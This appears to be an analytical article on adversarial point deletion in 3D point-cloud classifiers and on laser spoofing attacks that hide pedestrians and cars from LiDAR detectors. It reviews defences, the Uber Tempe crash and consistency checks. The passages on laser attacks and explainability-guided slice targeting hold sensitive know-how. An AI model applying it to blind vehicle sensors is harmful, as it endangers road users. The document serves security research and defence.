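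A small critical set does not reliably indicate fragility. *DG-MVP* (2025) counted how many of 1,024 points remained in use after max pooling and found about 95 in PointNet++, 151 in DGCNN and 221 in GDANet. Networks that used more points were also more accurate on objects from unfamiliar datasets. PointNet++ and DGCNN rank in the same order under Zheng and colleagues' attack, but PointNet, which did worst in that attack, has a larger critical set than either of them relative to the size of the cloud. The counts are not fully comparable, because a point that reaches the last pooling step in PointNet++ summarises a neighbourhood of points.

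### Newer classifiers and defences

Recent tests that delete chosen points found smaller losses of accuracy, mainly because they delete fewer points. *Beyond Defenses* removed the 100 most salient of 2,048 points, about 5%, from each ModelNet40 object, while Zheng and colleagues removed almost 20%. Five undefended networks, from PointNet to PointMLP, lost only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy in the *Beyond Defenses* test. Yet that test removed three times as many points as ISO needed for the man in the winter coat. Either few objects have such small damaging deletions, or saliency scores often fail to find them.

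The defence in *Beyond Defenses* trains a network to give similar outputs for slightly rotated and jittered copies of a shape. It raised average accuracy under eight attacks by 20 percentage points, but almost none of the gain came from the attack that deletes points. Four of the five networks did slightly worse against that attack with the defence than without it.

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) reports a larger improvement. Its defence, which steers a network with small sets of learned values called prompts, raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 53.0% to 78.3% under an attack that deletes 200 points. Much of this gain came from a better classifier overall, since accuracy without any attack also rose, from 71.0% to 90.5%. The loss caused by deletion shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 12.

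Hiding points during training is one way to make a network rely on more of them. *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) keeps a random subset of each training cloud, makes small subsets more likely as training goes on, and repeats the remaining points to restore the original number. The network therefore cannot rely on complete objects. But PointNet already handled random loss well without this training, whereas an attacker can remove all the points from one part of the shape.

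Li, Ma and Yin (2026), in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, take the opposite approach and discard the most influential points, reasoning that in a damaged cloud these are often stray. They count how many pooled features each point supplies, much as Zheng and colleagues' critical-set rule did, and keep only the points with the lowest counts. They apply this to large pre-trained networks, training small additional modules while leaving the networks' original weights unchanged.

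Accuracy on undamaged ModelNet40 objects stayed above 91% for Point-BERT, Point-MAE and ULIP-2. The less influential points evidently carry enough information to identify most objects if training has prepared the network to use them. This suggests that networks fail more because of what they learn to rely on than because the remaining points lack information.

For all three networks, the method reduced errors when points were missing at random across the whole object, but slightly increased them when local patches were missing. Local gaps are closer to the clustered deletions that Zheng and colleagues' attack produced. On damaged scans of real objects, the method helped ULIP-2 and another large network, Uni3D, but Point-BERT and Point-MAE did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested only accidental damage, and an attacker who knew the selection rule could target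 the points it keeps.

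## What the results mean for vehicles and robots

### The safety argument and the Uber crash

Wicker and Kwiatkowska presented their results as a warning about safety. When they wrote, researchers were already adapting 3D networks to recognise objects for self-driving cars and to find landing sites for drones. Such machines rarely get a complete view of an object. They argued that a self-driving car may plan its path badly if its network mistakes a pedestrian for a plant, and cited a death in Arizona as a real case of this problem.

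That death occurred in Tempe on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

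These changes affected how the software predicted the woman's movement. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and, as a result, usually treated her as stationary. When a label did persist, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres away, too close to stop within Uber's braking limits. When the LiDAR data first produced the label "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42.

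Misclassification therefore played a part in the crash. But nobody had attacked the car, its software reported no sensor failure, and the LiDAR kept detecting the woman until the crash. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. The case supports Wicker and Kwiatkowska's point that mislabeling objects can be dangerous on the road, but it is not evidence that missing points cause mislabeling. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

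### Deleted points and real occlusion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska tested networks that classified one object at a time, without the surrounding scene, a camera image or earlier scans. They did not test a vehicle, a drone or a robot. The man whom PointNet labelled as a plant was a computer-designed object from ModelNet40. The KITTI task had no pedestrian class, so no experiment used a real LiDAR scan of a pedestrian.

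The deletions also differed from those that real obstacles cause. An obstacle blocks every laser beam that hits it, so it hides a connected patch of what is behind it and adds its own points to the scan. A lamp post might hide a vertical strip of a parked car, but it would not hide 26 chosen points and leave their neighbours visible. Rain and dust can remove scattered points, but that is closer to random loss, after which PointNet still classifies objects well.

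We can therefore learn little from ISO's results about how much real occlusion a network can tolerate. An obstacle could cause only a small subset of the deletions that ISO can make. The smallest damaging deletion in that subset may be much larger than the one ISO finds, or the subset may contain none. Restricting the search to patches that an obstacle could hide would give a more relevant figure, but Wicker and Kwiatkowska didn't try this. Certified guarantees against deletion do apply to real occlusion, since they cover every deletion up to a certain size, but they don't cover the points that the obstacle adds.

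Another difference is that a self-driving car has to find objects before it can label them. A detector takes in the whole scan, proposes boxes around possible objects, and discards duplicates and boxes with low confidence. Missing points can shift a box or lower its confidence until the object drops out of the results. Failing to detect an object can be worse than mislabelling it. In the Tempe crash, the software briefly planned a path around the woman while it had her labelled as "other", and it could not have done so without detecting her.

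### Removing points with a laser

An attacker can shine a laser at a LiDAR to make it lose or misplace genuine measurements. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used this to hide objects from a moving car. As the car drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time. In another test, a pedestrian walking 4 metres in front of a stationary LiDAR vanished completely from the point cloud. The attack weakened with distance and in daylight, and the team tested it on only one model of LiDAR, an older spinning type.

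Newer LiDARs have features that prevent interference between neighbouring sensors. Some vary the timing of their pulses, and some mark their pulses so that the sensor can recognise the reflections. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine LiDAR models and found that the attack by Cao and colleagues fails against either feature. A different attack still worked on most of the sensors. In an outdoor demonstration, it hid five real cars from a detector for more than 10 seconds. When the team modelled this attack's effect on detectors, varied timing reduced its success by 35% on average compared with the older sensor, and marked pulses reduced it by 63%.

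Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the tests to realistic speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At the top speed, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 metres.

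The evidence is weaker for a newer LiDAR with marked pulses. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 50% of scans under an improved attack and 51% without one, so the attack had no visible effect. Between 30 and 40 metres, the attack raised the miss rate from 47% to 87%. Beyond 40 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian every time under attack.

The same team also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle hit an inflatable mock car, whereas without the attack it had stopped 7 metres short. It travelled at only 5 km/h for safety. Nobody in these studies attacked a commercial robotaxi, and Sato and colleagues note that such vehicles may have their own countermeasures.

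These experiments show that an attacker can make points vanish, but the attacks don't exploit the weakness that Wicker and Kwiatkowska found. The Autoware vehicle detected objects by grouping nearby points into clusters, without a neural network, and it failed because most of the mock car's points were gone. In the tests at speed, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to defeat the neural detector completely. ISO sometimes needed to remove less than 2%, but no laser attack in these studies could pick out individual points as ISO does.

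ISO is also too slow for a moving car. It needed about 5 seconds per KITTI object, and in that time a typical LiDAR would produce about 50 new point clouds, each with slightly different points.

### Choosing which part of the view to disturb

In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) looked for weak spots that an attacker could identify in advance. They studied two widely used LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, on recorded street scenes. They scored the parts of each object with Integrated Gradients, which Tan and Kotthaus had applied to single objects, then added up the scores over many scenes to make one map for all cars and another for all pedestrians.

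To simulate an attack, they divided the view into slices one degree wide and removed or shifted all the points in the slices that the map ranked highest. For cars 5 to 8 metres ahead in KITTI, disturbing 30 slices reduced PointPillars' recall, the share of cars it finds, to zero. It took 50 slices when they were chosen at random.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing slices well. The 50 slices made up the entire region under attack, which You and colleagues had set at 1.5 times the size of the box around the car. If that factor applies to length and width, the car fills very roughly two-thirds of the region, or 33 slices. The best 30 slices may therefore have covered most of the car, while many of the random ones fell on empty space beside it.

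Comparing the new method with earlier attacks is more informative, because those also aimed at the object. With 20 slices on nuScenes, another street-scene dataset, the new method hid 96.55% of cars. Simulated versions of two earlier attacks, aimed at the middle of the car, hid 78.29% (Sato and colleagues) and 73.47% (Cao and colleagues). With three slices on KITTI pedestrians, the new method hid 97.00% and the earlier ones about 74%. Where the attacker aims evidently matters for detectors as well as classifiers.

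Even a few slices can cover a large part of an object, however. At 10 metres, three one-degree slices are about half a metre wide, roughly the width of a person. Five slices hid 94.5% of cars at about 25 metres, where they span 2.2 metres, more than the width of most cars. None of these results came from a deletion nearly as small as ISO's, which removed 26 points out of 2,048.

An attacker would not need to know exactly which detector a car uses. A map made with PointPillars hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND. A map made from KITTI scenes worked on nuScenes about as well as one made from nuScenes. The maps are also made before the attack, so the attacker does not have to run a slow search for each new scan.

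All of this took place on a computer. You and colleagues edited recorded point clouds and re-created the earlier attacks in the same way. They simulated some physical limits, and the attack still hid more than 94% of cars when its aim was off by an amount typical of real equipment. But no one has yet shown that a laser can disturb the chosen slices of a real car's view while the car drives through traffic.

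Making detectors more sensitive would solve only part of the problem. Sato and colleagues trained PointPillars on five datasets and found that the versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could detect a car from as few as 10 randomly chosen points. It was harder to hide real cars from these versions, but they were also the easiest to trick into detecting cars that did not exist. The versions trained on Waymo and Apollo had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A car that brakes for objects that aren't there is dangerous too, so designers have to balance the two kinds of error.

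### Fusion, tracking and consistency checks

A self-driving car can combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, which is called sensor fusion. An attack on the LiDAR leaves the camera image intact, so in principle the car could still detect a pedestrian whom the attack hid from the LiDAR.

Whether a camera can make up for missing LiDAR points depends on how the system combines the data. Cao and colleagues simulated their attack on three systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data, leaving the camera images untouched. They removed four degrees of the LiDAR's view, about half of what it took to hide a pedestrian completely. Detection rates for pedestrians fell from 73%, 80% and 63% to 4% in all three. One of the systems, from Autoware, accepts an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it misses any object that either sensor fails to detect. Another finds candidates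 in the camera image but needs LiDAR points to place them in space.

A system that accepted an object from either sensor would be harder to blind, but it would also pass on both sensors' false detections. Sato and colleagues (2025) conclude that fusion generally improves robustness but is "far from being sufficient as a defense". Their evidence is mainly that current self-driving systems depend heavily on LiDAR and that researchers have found attacks on cameras and radar too. They did not test a modern fusion system designed to keep working without LiDAR.

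Tracking over time should help against brief failures. A car that has tracked a pedestrian for several seconds can keep treating her as present when one scan misses her, so a missed detection need not lead to a crash, as Sato and colleagues pointed out in their earlier study. A wrong label in one scan may also be corrected in the next, which is a good reason not to read ISO's results as crash rates.

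Longer attacks are harder to bridge. At 60 km/h a car takes three seconds to get from 70 to 20 metres from a pedestrian, and the 2025 attack hid the pedestrian for almost all of that stretch. Tracking also cannot help with an object that the car has never detected. Even if the object reappears, a car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a can stop only if the remaining distance d satisfies

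d > v² / (2a).

A car braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h travels about 20 metres before it stops, not counting reaction time. Cao and colleagues found in a driving simulator that a car could hit an obstacle hidden for only 40% of the journey, although they assumed the attack removed every point in the targeted area.

Consistency checks look for signs that something is wrong with the scan itself. One kind looks for shadows, the empty areas behind solid objects that the laser beams can't reach. An object's shadow may remain after an attacker has removed the object's own points. Cao and colleagues' version of the check caught 91.2% of simulated attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of normal scenes. A second team (You and colleagues) rebuilt a related check from its published description and ran it on 7,481 normal KITTI scenes. It raised false alarms in 60.96% of them, mostly because it mistook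 naturally sparse areas for shadows. Some of these errors may come from the reconstruction, since the original code was not available. Even so, a car could not brake every time such a check raised an alarm.

Cao and colleagues had more success with a simpler check, which looks for any gap of more than one degree in the directions from which the LiDAR receives points. It detected every attack they simulated or recorded, and 99.98% of normal KITTI scenes passed. But the check works only if the attack leaves an empty gap, and the later attacks by Sato and colleagues scatter false points across the affected area instead.

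Sato and colleagues expect this random pattern to be easy to detect, though they have not tested a detector for it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) suggests that repairing the damage is harder. It describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, and proposes recovering the scene from the sensor's raw signal. The two views are compatible, since a car might detect that its LiDAR is under attack without being able to tell what is in front of it.

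Robots face a related problem, because many use LiDAR to work out their own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated an attack on this process in a real robot during a long journey. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defence that compares the robot's LiDAR-estimated position with the movement measured by its inertial sensors. The defence detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting position errors. However, it cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian, because inertial sensors measure only the robot's own motion.

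A car that detects an attack still needs a safe response. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as human drivers should when they cannot see well. False alarms are then a practical problem even for a very accurate check. At ten scans per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.02% means one false alarm about every eight minutes. The car could avoid many of these by waiting for several alarms in a row before slowing down, but at 60 km/h it travels another 1.7 metres with every scan.
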